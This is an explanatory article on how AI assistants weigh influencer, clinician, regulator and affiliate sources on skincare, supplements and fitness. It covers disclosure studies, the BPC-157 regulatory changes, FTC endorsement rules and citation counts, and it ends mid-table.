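# How AI assistants should judge and convey source authority in fields dominated by influencers

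## How influencer advice reaches an AI assistant

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI what to put on their skin, which supplements to take and how to train. An assistant has no experience of its own in these matters and works from what people have written and said. Every answer therefore involves a judgement about source authority, meaning how much weight to give a source on a particular question, given what the source can know and why it speaks.

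That judgement is harder in skincare, supplements and fitness than in a field like cardiology, because influencers supply so much of the advice. Influencers are people who recommend products or practices to an online following that their income or standing depends on. *Moms, Coaches, Doctors, Entrepreneurs* (Stocking, Widjaya and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, asked people who get health information from influencers or podcasts which topics they often hear about. Fitness came first at 44%, while beauty or personal appearance reached 34%, supplements or cleanses 29% and mainstream medicine 17%.

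### Why these fields attract influencers

Results in all three fields come slowly and are hard to observe. Someone who starts a new cream, a magnesium capsule or a lifting programme waits weeks for a change and can't see what would have happened without it. Acne often clears without help, sleep varies from month to month, and beginners get stronger on almost any programme. A product that does nothing will therefore still get sincere testimonials. Before-and-after photographs can't show why skin changed, but Parga and Coven (2025), in *When Diet Trends Go Viral*, a review of skin problems linked to diets and supplements, note that such images amplify the pull of online trends in dermatology.

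Sellers also need little or no proof before they sell. Ricke and Seifert (2024) explain in *Disinformation on dietary supplements by German influencers on Instagram* that German law treats supplements as food, so no authority tests or approves them and the manufacturer alone is responsible for dose and safety. Parga and Coven add that neither the US Food and Drug Administration nor most countries require supplements to be reviewed for efficacy or safety before sale. Most cosmetics in the United States also go on sale without the agency's approval, and workout plans need no license. Being on sale is therefore almost no evidence that a collagen powder works, though it is some evidence that a prescription drug does.

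Supplement sellers also have money for promotion. The pharmacologists Ricke and Seifert found that the supplements in their sample cost between €0.002 and €6.09 per day, with a median of €0.42. German price rules for medicines do not apply to these products, and Ricke and Seifert could not tell whether the more expensive ones did more good. They did not measure profit margins, but prices that vary this freely leave room for discounts and commissions. People can also buy supplements on the platforms where influencers promote them. TikTok Shop is now the fourth-largest online health and beauty retailer in the United States, and vitamins and supplements are its largest subcategory in that field, according to market data in EMARKETER's *Influencers and AI now guide more wellness choices than doctors*.

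### The kinds of voice

An assistant that looks up a topic such as creatine or sunscreen will find claims from eight kinds of speaker. These speakers differ in what they can know and in what they earn by speaking.

| Voice | Who this is | What they are placed to know | What they earn from the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Someone who runs or reviews studies | Average effects across a study's participants | Salary and grants, some from industry |
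| Clinician | A doctor, nurse, dietitian or physiotherapist who treats patients | How patients respond, common side effects | Fees, and sometimes sales of their own products |
| Regulator | A public body that sets rules for products and claims | Legal limits, safety warnings, recalls | Usually nothing from any one product |
| Brand | The company that makes or sells the product | Ingredients, dose, its own test results | The sale |
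| Paid influencer | An influencer who receives money, goods or commission from a seller | Their own use of the product, if they use it | The seller's payment |
| Unpaid enthusiast | Someone who posts about the field with no tie to a seller | Long personal use, comparisons between products | Attention, which may bring offers later |
| Affiliate publisher | A site that earns a commission when readers buy through its links | Side-by-side tests, if it runs any | The commission |
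| Ordinary user | A buyer who leaves a review or comment | How the product felt or worked in one case | Usually nothing |

Real people can fit more than one of these rows. Stocking and colleagues examined the profiles of 6,828 health and wellness influencers, each with at least 100,000 followers on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. Of these influencers, 41% describe themselves as some kind of health professional, 31% as coaches and 28% as entrepreneurs, and many claim more than one label. The "health professional" category ranges from surgeons to massage therapists, and only 17% of the influencers mention conventional medicine, such as being a doctor, dentist or nurse. Researchers make up 3% of the influencers, and 16% give no background.

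These are self-descriptions, which are also what an assistant gets when it reads a profile. The entrepreneurs' profiles typically mention a studio or practice they own, or products and treatments they offer, so more than a quarter of the whole group has an evident commercial interest, even without counting sponsorship deals.

### How common promotion and non-disclosure are

A material connection is any tie between a speaker and a seller that could change how much weight the audience gives the speaker's recommendation. Examples include ownership, sponsored content, for which the speaker received money, goods or another benefit from the seller, and affiliate links, which are links or codes that pay the publisher a commission when a reader buys. A disclosure is a statement, made where the audience will see it, that a material connection exists. Nobody has published an overall rate of undisclosed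 promotion across skincare, supplements and fitness. The closest studies are small, and each measures something different.

*A Deep Dive Into Instagram's Top Skinfluencers* (Johnson, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) tracked 20 American skincare accounts for a month in spring 2021, taking the five with the most followers from each of four groups: physicians, physician assistants, nurse practitioners and aestheticians. Eight of the 20 posted about products from their own brands, and physicians did so most, averaging 10.4 posts each. Sponsored posts were scarce. Even aestheticians, who had the most, averaged only 1.8 each, compared with 70 posts about skincare products. The count excludes undisclosed deals, and 20 accounts is a tiny sample. Still, it suggests that the top skincare influencers' usual commercial tie to the products they post about is owning the brand, which a search for the word "sponsored"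 would miss.

In *How healthy are food and beverage products promoted by TikTok influencers?*, Dupuis, Musicus and colleagues (2026) collected 8,871 videos from the top 100 TikTok influencers in the United States in July 2022. About 15% of the videos featured a food, drink or supplement, and nearly half of those showed the product's brand. Of the branded videos, 69% had no sponsorship disclosure, a result the team first reported in an earlier paper.

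A missing disclosure does not prove that the influencer was paid, since some people drink energy drinks on camera because they like them. The true share of hidden advertising in those videos could therefore be anywhere from zero to 69%. Only 25 of the products were supplements. Dupuis and colleagues counted ten types of disclosure, many of them ambiguous, such as a hashtag made of the brand's name. The US Federal Trade Commission regulates influencer marketing, but the team points to gaps that let influencers omit disclosures without consequence.

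Ricke and Seifert searched Instagram for German posts about supplements from 2021 to 2023 by people with more than 10,000 followers. Their final sample had 105 products in 78 posts by 61 influencers. The influencers offered a discount code for 63% of the products, most often for 10% off, and gave the price of only one. The search used hashtags including the German for "dietary supplement" and the word "influencer", so it probably caught more advertising than a random sample of supplement posts would.

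The study's most useful comparison for anyone building an assistant is between the posts and the manufacturers' own information. Manufacturers gave an overdose warning for 90% of the products and the dose as a percentage of the reference intake for 97%. The influencers gave neither for any product, so an assistant that read only their posts would find discount offers but no information about dose. Seven of the 105 products exceeded the upper intake level that the European Food Safety Authority considers safe for long-term use. Manufacturers have the most obvious motive to sell, but they were the better source on dose because the law requires them to print it.

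### How many people rely on influencers and AI

The best current figures for the United States come from a Pew survey of 5,111 adults in October 2025. Stocking and colleagues report that 40% of adults, and half of those under 50, ever get health and wellness information from influencers or podcasts. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey that 22% get health information from AI chatbots at least sometimes. Including those who do so "rarely" raises the chatbot figure to 40% as well.

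People judge health information from social media and chatbots differently. Of those who get it from social media, 47% call it not too accurate or not at all accurate, and 7% call it highly accurate. Most people who get it from chatbots call it somewhat accurate. A reader may therefore trust a chatbot answer based on an Instagram caption when they would not have trusted the caption itself. Two-thirds of the influencers' audience mostly come across the advice by chance, whereas people who ask an assistant are looking for an answer. Pew found that 73% of adults consider it extremely or very important for people who give them health information to be open about conflicts of interest.

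The communications firm Edelman, which surveys trust every year, questioned 16,009 people online in 16 countries, including the United States, in February and March 2026 (Edelman, 2026). It found that 35% use AI to manage their health. Of these, 81% use it for recommendations on sleep, exercise or nutrition, which is over a quarter of all respondents.

Edelman also reported that "uncredentialed sources" have an edge over people's own doctors on diet (42% against 35%) and on vitamins and supplements (40% against 33%). EMARKETER covered the survey under a headline about influencers and AI guiding more wellness choices than doctors. The published figures support a much weaker claim, because Edelman's group also includes friends and family, people with the same health condition and spiritual leaders, and each percentage covers only people who had already said that source influenced their health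 decisions. An assistant that retrieved the headline but not the chart would pass on the stronger claim.

### The routes into an answer

The oldest route is training. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, and the blog posts, product reviews and forum threads in that collection all shape its predictions. The trained model contains no reliable record of which page contributed what. If a hundred sites copied one brand's press release about a serum, and the developer did not remove the duplicates, the model trained on the same claim a hundred times. By the time the model answers, the claim is usually no longer linked to any disclosure that appeared on those pages.

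In retrieval, by contrast, an assistant searches for pages and reads them before it answers, so it can pass on a page's author, date and sometimes a disclosure. With video, the assistant often receives only a transcript or a caption. If the only sign of payment is a label that the app displays over the picture, the transcript will not include it.

Shopping feeds are a third source of material. Merchants supply structured lists of products with names, prices and images, and an assistant can turn them into a comparison. The news site The Keyword describes how Google's AI Mode and Gemini app return structured shopping results in response to a plain-language description. It also gives comparing skincare products as an example of what people can ask Meta AI to do. The product descriptions in a feed come from sellers, which introduces a bias separate from any advertising that the assistant's company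 sells.

The newest route is through assistants that social platforms run themselves. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has built this route in stages and announced some features before they were available. In April 2026 Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presented a new model and plans to include Reels (short videos), photos and posts in its answers, "with credit back to the content creators". At launch the model could link to public posts about a place or a trending topic, according to the news report *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, which compared this to the way xAI's Grok uses posts on X. Retail Brew (2026) also described citing users' recommendations as a future feature. Product advice was further along. EMARKETER's *Meta debuts Muse Spark to power AI across its apps* reported a shopping mode that takes context from the creators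 and communities a user follows.

In June Meta announced AI Mode for Facebook, a search tab that writes answers from public posts. Its sources include discussions in Facebook Groups and captions of public Reels (The American Bazaar, 2026), as well as Marketplace listings (The Next Web, *Facebook now has an AI search engine*), so one reply can mix a stranger's opinion with a seller's offer. In September Meta launched Muse, a free personal agent that answers questions and helps people buy things (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches Muse personal AI*). On 24 November Bell (2026) wrote in *Meta is bringing Muse to Instagram* that Instagram will prompt people to use Muse to sort through their saved content. For many users that will include skincare routines and workouts from creators they follow.

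Crediting a creator tells the user who made the video, but not whether a seller paid for it. In *Meta’s New Facebook ‘AI Mode’ Pulls From Groups, Reels, and Posts*, TechRepublic reminded businesses that public posts, brand pages and creator content can shape how AI tools summarise information. This gives companies a reason to pay for posts that hardly anyone sees, as long as an assistant reads them.

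### What a YouTube citation means

Video is already a source for AI-generated health answers. Deda (2026), in *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites*, analysed 50,807 German-language health queries run from Berlin in December 2025. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it generates above its ordinary search results, contained 465,823 citations for these queries. YouTube was the most cited domain, with 20,621 citations (4.43%), followed by the public broadcaster NDR (3.04%) and the MSD Manuals, a medical reference work (2.08%). In the ordinary results for the same queries, YouTube ranked only 11th.

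Deda works for SE Ranking, which sells tools for tracking visibility in search and AI answers and so has an interest in the finding that the two differ. The comparison with ordinary results also leaves out the special boxes where Google often shows videos, so the jump from 11th place to first looks bigger than it would to a user.

More importantly, a hospital can post a lecture on YouTube and so can a teenager promoting a product, so a citation of youtube.com doesn't show who made the video. Ranking sources by domain also favours platforms like YouTube, whatever the quality of their contents, because every YouTube video counts towards a single domain while citations of hospitals and clinics are spread over hundreds of websites. Deda checked the 25 most-cited videos and found that hospitals, clinics, health organisations and similar medical channels had made 24 of them. For a question about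 how to do a squat or apply a cream, a video from a physiotherapist or dermatologist may even be the best source.

However, those 25 videos account for less than 1% of the YouTube links, and nobody has classified the rest, so the study does not show whether influencers dominate AI Overviews or are absent from them. Deda also put 34% of all citations in a "more reliable" group, but sorted them by type of organisation. That group includes online pharmacies, which may well sell the supplements a user is asking about.

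On average, only 36% of the pages that an AI Overview cited appeared in Google's first ten ordinary results, and about a quarter did not appear in the first hundred. A user who distrusted the summary and searched again would often not come across the pages it cited.

### Three risks

The most immediate risk is that an assistant will repeat a paid recommendation in its own neutral voice without disclosing the payment. For example, an influencer promotes a magnesium capsule with a 10% discount code, and an assistant reads the caption and tells the user that many people take this brand for sleep. That may be true, but the user has read an advertisement without knowing it.

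An assistant may also defer to popularity, because claims that many people repeat have more influence in training and posts with large audiences are easier to find. But a follower count measures reach rather than accuracy, and a hundred posts about one serum may all come from a single marketing campaign.

The remaining risk comes from trying to fix the other two. An assistant that discounts paid and popular sources has to decide who is credible for millions of users at once. It may rank dermatologists above aestheticians, or unpaid reviewers above brands, and often it will be right. But the creators it passes over aren't told, and users see only the answer. Unless outsiders can inspect or contest the ranking, nobody can hold the assistant accountable for it.

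## Deciding what kind of source a question needs

Suppose a user asks an assistant, "Does collagen powder improve skin, and which one should I buy?" Collagen is a protein that gives skin much of its strength, and sellers break animal collagen into small fragments that dissolve in a drink. In this invented case the assistant searches and finds six sources:

- a systematic review, which pools the published trials
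- a regulator's page on the rules for supplements
- a video by a dermatologist whom a collagen brand paid
- a "best collagen powders" list on a site that earns affiliate commission
- a post by a fitness influencer with two million followers and a discount code
- a forum thread in which users compare powders

An assistant that ranks these six from most to least credible will go wrong somewhere, because credibility depends on the question. This user has asked five: whether collagen works, whether it is safe, what is in the tub and whether it is legal, what it is like to use, and whether it is good value. The review, which most people would rank first, contains nothing about which powder clumps in cold coffee. The forum users know about the clumping but can't know whether the powder did anything for their skin.

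### Five questions and who can answer them

Finding out whether collagen works requires comparing people who take it with similar people who don't. Researchers do this in randomised trials, which assign people to collagen or a placebo by chance. A single user has no comparison group. This hardly matters for quick, strong effects, since anyone can stop and restart their evening coffee and learn within a week or two whether it keeps them awake. Collagen trials commonly last 8 to 12 weeks, and researchers still disagree about what the results show. Grimes and Mahto (2026), in *Hydrolyzed Collagen for Skin Aging Meta‐Analyses Are Unreliable*, dispute even the pooled results.

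Questions about safety need other evidence, because a trial of a hundred people can detect an average improvement and still miss a harm that affects one user in a thousand. Rare harms usually come to light through doctors' case reports and the complaints that regulators collect. Parga and Coven describe how too much selenium, a mineral in many beauty supplements, can make hair fall out within days or weeks. Some of these poisonings came from a liquid supplement that the maker had mixed wrongly, a danger that a trial of correctly made selenium capsules would not have revealed.

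Laboratory tests are the right source for what a product contains. The manufacturer knows the intended recipe, but only a test of the finished product shows what the buyer gets. The regulator can settle whether a product is legal, because its permission makes the product legal. That permission doesn't make the product effective, and the regulator's staff have to judge effectiveness by reading the trials, like everyone else.

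Users are the best source on how a product feels and whether it fits into daily life. They know whether a powder tastes of fish or upsets the stomach, and whether a five-day training plan is bearable alongside a job. Trials rarely measure these things. The most useful source is often someone with the same skin type or working hours as the person asking.

Value has to come last because it depends on the other answers. An assistant can work out the price per gram from shop listings, but if collagen does nothing, even the cheapest tub is a waste of money. If it has a small effect, only the user can decide whether that is worth €30 a month.

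### Sorting the six collagen sources

| Source | What it can help with | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic review | Average effect on skin, common side effects | Rare harms, taste, which brand to buy |
| Regulator's page | What the law requires of sellers, warnings and recalls | Whether collagen improves skin |
| Dermatologist's sponsored video | How skin ages, who should be careful, what patients report | Whether the sponsor's powder beats the others |
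| Affiliate "best of" list | Prices and serving sizes, and taste if the staff tried the powders | Whether any of the powders work |
| Fitness influencer's post | How one person uses the powder, if they use it | Whether it changed that person's skin |
| Forum thread | Taste, clumping, upset stomachs, complaints about price | What caused a change in skin, how common a side effect is |

Having two million followers does not make the influencer more knowledgeable. The dermatologist's training provides relevant knowledge to the extent that it matches the question, but the brand's payment is a reason to discount the dermatologist's recommendations.

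None of the six sources has tested what is in any tub, so the assistant should either search again for an independent laboratory test or leave that question open.

"Which one should I buy?" needs a further step, which is to check whether the evidence on collagen applies to a particular brand. *Peptides in Aesthetic Dermatology*, a review of the field, warns that trial findings do not transfer to an uncharacterised collagen powder merely because it contains the same amount of protein, since the animal source, fragment size and other ingredients can all differ. An affiliate list that puts "studies show collagen works" above ten brands skips this step, unless those brands sell the preparations that researchers tested. The assistant can check by comparing the product in the trial with the manufacturer's specification, which makes the brand a necessary source for this question.

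### Experience as evidence

Users and practitioners sometimes know things that researchers have not measured. Laboratory tests of how well a sunscreen blocks ultraviolet light may not show that it leaves a grey film on dark brown skin, but people with dark skin notice the first time they put it on. They also know which foundation ranges stop several shades too light for them. An acne cream that did well in a trial won't help people who give it up after a fortnight because it stings too much.

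Athletes and coaches have been ahead of the research too. In 1977 the American College of Sports Medicine said that anabolic steroids at medically approved doses often gave healthy adults no significant gain in strength. Lifters who took far larger doses insisted that the drugs worked, and in 1996 a placebo-controlled trial of high-dose testosterone confirmed that they did. The lifters had seen the effect of doses that the earlier studies hadn't tried, but they couldn't have known what those doses would do to their hearts over twenty years.

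The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls one way of wrongly ignoring such people "testimonial injustice". In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), she defines it as giving a speaker too little credibility because of a prejudice about the kind of person the speaker is. Her best-known example is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man whom a white jury disbelieves although the evidence supports him. She also describes a quieter form, in which prejudice keeps people from asking the speaker at all.

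Assistants need to guard against the quieter form in particular. A developer might tell an assistant to use only journals and government sites for health questions. That rule need not come from prejudice, so it may not meet Fricker's definition, but it excludes the people on a menopause forum even on questions they can answer best. Nickel, Copp and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Marketing of Non-Evidence-Based Women's Health Interventions*, note that women's health has long been underfunded and under-researched, and that influencers and companies now fill the space. In such a field, an assistant that relies only on trials will often have no answer to give.

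Nickel and colleagues also show one way to use personal experience for the questions it can answer. They are studying how people promote five doubtful health products and tests to women, and they pay women from a consumer panel to work as partners on the study. The women helped choose the five topics based on what appears in their own feeds, then searched for the posts. The team relies on published research to judge whether the products work.

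Fricker's argument is about prejudice, but a speaker who deserves a fair hearing can still be wrong about what caused a result. In *Safety and Efficacy of a Hydrolyzed Collagen Formulation (HYCOS)*, a 12-week trial, skin hydration rose about as much in the placebo group as in the collagen group. Someone taking the placebo could have truthfully posted measurements showing that their skin had become more hydrated. Skin also changes with the weather, and people tend to start a treatment when their skin looks its worst.

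Forums also lose the people whom a product didn't suit. Parga and Coven raise this problem about a survey of people on the carnivore diet, which excludes almost all plant foods. Few participants reported skin problems from vitamin deficiency, but people who had felt ill and quit the diet were less likely to take part. Sellers can also exploit people's demand to be heard, for example by starting a sales pitch with "Doctors don't listen to you", which may be true. Nickel and colleagues point to their own earlier work on how commercial interests co-opt narratives in women's health.

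Reports of harm should count for more than reports of benefit, because a needless warning usually harms the user less than a missed one. For *People Say These Peptides Hurt Them*, Maxmen (2026) interviewed Dylan Meetze, who decided to try BPC-157 after listening to the podcast of Andrew Huberman, a Stanford neuroscientist. BPC-157 is an experimental peptide, a short chain of amino acids, that influencers promote for muscle injuries and gut trouble. Meetze took it as a nasal spray and felt horrible by the third day. He described months of fatigue, anxiety and twitching muscles. On Reddit, other users have described panic attacks, insomnia and blurred vision.

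Meetze is the authority on how he felt, but he can't know that BPC-157 caused it, or even that his spray contained the dose on the label. Gounder (2026), in *HHS gave 6 peptides permission without proof*, cites an analysis of about 6,400 peptide samples that buyers and sellers sent to a testing laboratory. In more than a third, the dose differed from the label by over 10%. People who feel fine also have less reason to post. Still, hardly anyone has studied this drug in humans, so its users have much of the information there is. An assistant should tell someone who asks about BPC-157 that these reports exist and that nobody has established the cause.

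### When nobody has run the trial

BPC-157 has been studied in very few people. Gounder, a physician, cites a 2026 systematic review of its use for injuries that found three human studies with 30 people in all. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counted about 80 people who had received it in human studies of any kind. If a side effect affects one user in a hundred, the chance that none of 80 people would have it is 0.99 to the power of 80, or about 45%. So even if no one in that group had side effects, that would be weak evidence that BPC-157 is safe.

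The lack of trials does not show that the drug fails, either. McDermott's *PCAC backs majority of peptides in two-day public meeting*, a law firm's report on an FDA meeting, gives the supporters' explanation that companies struggle to patent simple molecules people have used for years, and without a patent have little reason to pay for the approval process. That plausibly explains why the evidence is missing, but it is no reason to think the drug works.

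When no trial exists, the assistant should decide how much evidence to ask for by how much harm a mistake could do. A new stretching routine is low-risk and easy to stop, so a coach's experience is enough to suggest trying it. Injecting something from a vial bought online is much riskier, so the assistant should not use testimonials in place of the missing trial.

A long record of use can help, but only if someone kept track of who took what and how they fared. The FDA considers past use when it evaluates drugs that pharmacies mix to order. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, the agency could not establish how widely pharmacies had made BPC-157, if at all, and did not accept sales through clinics and websites as proof that pharmacies had made it.

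### When official sources disagree

An assistant can't always settle such cases by deferring to the regulator. Different parts of the US government reached different conclusions about BPC-157 within a single year.

In 2023 the FDA placed BPC-157 in a category for substances with significant safety risks, which barred pharmacies from making it. In February 2026 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a self-described "big fan" of peptides, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the government would widen access. In April the FDA removed BPC-157 and 11 other peptides from the risk category, according to the law firm Orrick's *FDA Announces Removal of 12 Peptides from Category 2* (2026). FDA's *Bulk Drug Substances Nominated for Use in Compounding Under Section 503A* (2026) explains that those who had nominated the substances for pharmacy use had withdrawn the nominations. They could have done so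 whether or not BPC-157 was safe, so its removal from the category is not evidence about its safety. The removal also didn't make it legal for pharmacies to sell the drug, as Orrick warned.

In July the FDA considered seven peptides for its list of permitted ingredients. According to a briefing for its outside advisers (FDA, 2026), staff assess a substance's chemical identity, safety, effectiveness and past use separately, then weigh the four together. They proposed rejecting all seven peptides.

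The advisers backed six of the seven peptides, including BPC-157 by 8 votes to 6. Gounder reports that the FDA had appointed eight new committee members weeks earlier, six of them with ties to the wellness industry. *FDA Advisory Committee Recommends Adding Six of Seven Peptides to Compounding List* (2026), from the trade body American Med Spa Association, lists "medical freedom" among the reasons for voting yes, which is an argument about who should decide and doesn't show whether the drug works.

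On 28 October the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), announced that it did not intend to act against pharmacies that make the six peptides. Most of the FDA's scientific staff had opposed the policy, according to ABC News' *FDA scientists opposed the Trump administration's effort to ease peptides access* (2026). HHS itself said the policy does not "establish clinical safety and effectiveness", according to ABC News' *Some wellness peptides will become widely available, HHS says* (2026).

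An assistant that treated official permission as a general endorsement would have gone from warning against BPC-157 to recommending it within a few months. Once the question is split, much less has changed:

| Question about BPC-157 | Answer after October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Does it work? | Still unknown, with very little human research |
| Is it safe? | Still unknown |
| What is in it? | Somewhat better assured from a pharmacy, which must use a tested raw ingredient, though the policy adds no test of the finished vial |
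| Is it legal? | HHS does not intend to act against pharmacies that make it to prescription and meet its conditions |

Even the answer on legality depends on who is asking. International sports authorities treat BPC-157 as doping, so a competitive athlete needs a different answer from an office worker with a sore shoulder. State law matters too. AJMC (2026) reports that sellers in New York may not supply minors with peptides they promote for building muscle or losing weight.

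Splitting the question also clarifies disagreements between countries. Americans can buy melatonin, a hormone people take for sleep, off the shelf as a supplement, while in Britain it is a prescription medicine. That is mainly a difference in legal classification and does not show that the two countries disagree about whether melatonin helps people sleep.

Agencies sometimes read the evidence differently. The European Union banned the white colouring titanium dioxide from food in 2022, after its food safety authority concluded that it could no longer rule out damage to DNA. British advisers disagreed, and Great Britain kept the additive legal. In such cases, the assistant should state the law where the user lives and explain that the agencies differ over how much doubt is acceptable.

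### When an official page changes without new evidence

On 19 November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), also part of HHS, changed its page on vaccines and autism. The CDC now called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", according to Associated Press' *CDC website changed to contradict scientific conclusion that vaccines don’t cause autism* (2025). HHS argued that studies had not ruled out the possibility that they do. In Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025), the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics answered that more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people in seven countries had found no link.

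No study can rule out every conceivable effect, so by the department's standard nobody could ever call anything harmless. But these studies covered millions of people and showed that any effect is too small to detect.

The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", stayed at the top of the page with an asterisk. KFF Health News traced this to Senator Bill Cassidy, who had said that before Kennedy's confirmation he secured a promise that the CDC would keep such statements. An assistant that read only the heading would have given the right answer, but the heading was there because of a political bargain. The CDC revised the page again in July 2026 but still described the claim as not evidence-based (Funk, 2026, *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*).

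An assistant can assess a change like this without guessing at anyone's motives. It can look for new evidence behind the change and check whether the department applies the same standard of proof elsewhere. HHS did not apply the same standard to vaccines and peptides. In 2025 it treated studies of millions of people as insufficient to show that vaccines don't cause autism. In its 2026 peptide policy it played down the FDA reviewers' safety concerns about KPV, another of the six peptides, because they reflected "an absence of information rather than an observed signal".

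An assistant can report a health agency's current position, with its date, next to the research that contradicts it, even if some people object that a chatbot shouldn't second-guess the agency. The objection has merit, because agencies are often right to change their advice and usually know more than their critics. The assistant should also apply the same checks to changes in either direction, including the FDA's 2023 restriction of peptides, which Kennedy calls illegal.

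A model that finished training before November 2025 learned the CDC's old wording, while retrieval brings up the new wording. Developers often want the model to favor the newer text, which is right for recalls or for what a pharmacy may sell. When the question is whether something causes a disease, a newer page deserves more weight only if it is based on newer evidence.

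## Finding out who was paid

In the collagen example, three of the six sources had a financial reason to praise a powder. The example described these ties, but on the open web an assistant has to find them, often from a stripped-down copy of the page.

### Tracing a commercial tie

Before an assistant reads a web page, software usually reduces the page to plain text. The software tries to keep the article and discard menus, cookie notices, sidebars and footers, which would use up the limited amount of text a model can take in. Publishers often put their disclosures in those places. Extraction tools differ, so the same disclosure may reach one assistant and not another.

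The easiest check is to look for a disclosure on the page, using words such as "ad", "gifted", "partner" and "commission" in the page's language. Some disclosures remain when a page's text is extracted. For example, the text of Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* has a line above the headline warning that the site may earn commission from affiliate links. But the article is a news report about fraud, and the line covers the whole site, so it shows how the publisher earns money but not that anyone paid for this article.

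Assistants can more easily miss labels on videos, such as Instagram's "paid partnership" tag or text overlaid by the creator. A transcript does include a spoken "thanks to our sponsor", and some assistants can also examine the video frames, though this takes more computation.

Links and discount codes can also reveal a paid deal. An affiliate link contains a tag identifying the publisher the shop should pay. Text extraction commonly keeps a link's visible words but drops the address containing the tag. Google also asks publishers to mark paid links as "sponsored" in the page's code, which readers don't see and plain text leaves out. A developer can recover both signals by having the software keep link addresses and their labels. Discount codes are easier to spot because creators write them in captions or read them aloud. A code containing the influencer's name is good evidence of a deal,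 since the seller has to set it up, but a general code like SUMMER10 is weak evidence because anyone can copy it.

The assistant should also check who owns the site. The owner's name is usually on an About, contact or legal page, which the assistant has to fetch separately. The US Federal Trade Commission treats a company's review site as deceptive if it is disguised as independent. Its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) give the example of a trampoline manufacturer that reviews its own and its rivals' trampolines under the name of an independent institute. A supplement maker could do the same with protein powders.

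The speaker may also own the product, as several of the top skincare influencers in the study by Johnson and colleagues did. The profile often links to the shop, but an assistant that retrieved only the post hasn't read the profile. Searching for the speaker's name, the brand and the word "founder" will often show whether the speaker owns the product.

The slowest check is to trace the claim to its first appearance. The assistant searches for a distinctive phrase or number, such as "reduces wrinkles by 32%", and looks for the earliest page. If that page is the brand's press release, the later ones probably copied it. Publication dates can mislead, since some publishers put a new date on old text. The product may also have changed since it was endorsed. The FTC's guides let a creator leave an old endorsement up after the maker changes the formula, as long as viewers can clearly see the date.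 An assistant that omits the date could therefore pass on praise for the old formula as if it applied to the new one.

An assistant can't run all five checks on every page and still answer within seconds, so it should save them for the pages its recommendation depends on. It doesn't need to trace the owner of an affiliate site to use a price from it, because it can check the price at the shop.

### What the law makes people disclose

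The FTC's guides explain how the agency applies the general US ban on deceptive business practices. They are not a separate law, so the agency still has to show that a particular post was deceptive.

The FTC's definition of a material connection includes money, family relationships, free or discounted products, early access to a product, and even the chance of winning a prize or appearing on television. A free product counts even if it is unrelated to the one in the post, and even if the seller asked for nothing in return. Someone who gets a free bag of dog food through a programme whose members write reviews has a material connection, while someone who praises a dog food they bought themselves does not.

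Endorsers have to disclose a connection to a company when a "significant minority" of the audience doesn't understand or expect it. A film star who praises a snack's taste in a television commercial needs no disclosure, since viewers assume the company paid. A doctor in a television commercial doesn't have to disclose an ordinary fee either, but does have to disclose owning part of the company. If the company pays the same doctor to post on social media, the doctor must disclose the fee too, because followers might take the post for an independent opinion.

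This is a problem for assistants because the duty depends on the setting. A transcript of the television advertisement includes the doctor's praise but not the commercial break, from which viewers could tell they were watching an advertisement.

A disclosure must also be hard to miss and easy to understand. It must be made the same way as the claim, whether in the picture, aloud or both. In one FTC example, a vitamin company pays an influencer, and it is not enough to mention the payment only on a profile page or behind a "more" link. The platform's own disclosure tool can also be inadequate if the label appears for five seconds in small white letters on a pale background. In a video for influencers, the FTC tells them to disclose early in the message and not in "a bunch of hashtags".

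Some payments are deceptive even when clearly disclosed. A review site can earn affiliate commission if it tells readers, but it cannot sell higher places in its ranking. A manufacturer also cannot pay buyers $20 each for positive reviews, because the buyers have to be positive to get paid.

European Union law has similar rules. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which member states write into national law, prohibits traders from misleading people by hiding commercial intent that isn't clear from the context. It also bans some practices in all circumstances, including paying for editorial content without making that clear and posing as an ordinary consumer. Under European Commission guidance from 2021, free products, trips and commission count as payment, and influencers who regularly promote products can be traders themselves.

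The EU's Digital Services Act also requires platforms to let users declare commercial content and to show that declaration to viewers.

An FTC example about copying endorsements fits assistants well. A tennis player who has a deal with an eye clinic praises it in a post, and the clinic reposts it. If the player's disclosure doesn't show clearly in the repost, the clinic has to add one, because its audience would not expect the player to have a deal. An assistant with no tie to the clinic is not an advertiser, so it doesn't have this duty, but its users are as unlikely to know about the deal as the clinic's followers.

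### How often assistants cite pages with a commercial interest

The largest published count comes from GetCited, a Berlin agency that places comparison articles on media sites so that AI assistants recommend its clients. It therefore sells appearances in the kind of article it counted. *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes the study, which GetCited published in September 2026, after its partner DataPulse Research had released the same data in May.

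The two firms wrote 3,334 English questions, such as which payroll software to choose, about 748 types of product and service. In April 2026 an analytics platform asked ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, an AI search engine, these questions. GetCited then opened the cited pages in an automated browser and looked for 22 signs of commercial content, along with known shopping sections such as the New York Times's Wirecutter. The browser ran each page's scripts, so it could find notices that an assistant reading only the raw page would miss.

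Of 106,758 citations that GetCited could match to a page, 25.4% led to a page that disclosed a commercial interest. Affiliate pages made up most of these, at 21.4% of all citations. Partner content accounted for 2.9%, shopping sections for 2.0% and advertising labels for 1.8%, and some pages fell into more than one category. For a parallel set of German questions, the overall share was 29%.

| Assistant | Citations | Share leading to a disclosed commercial page | Answers with at least one such page | Answers mostly built on such pages |
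|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 33,155 | 31.1% | 89% | 17% |
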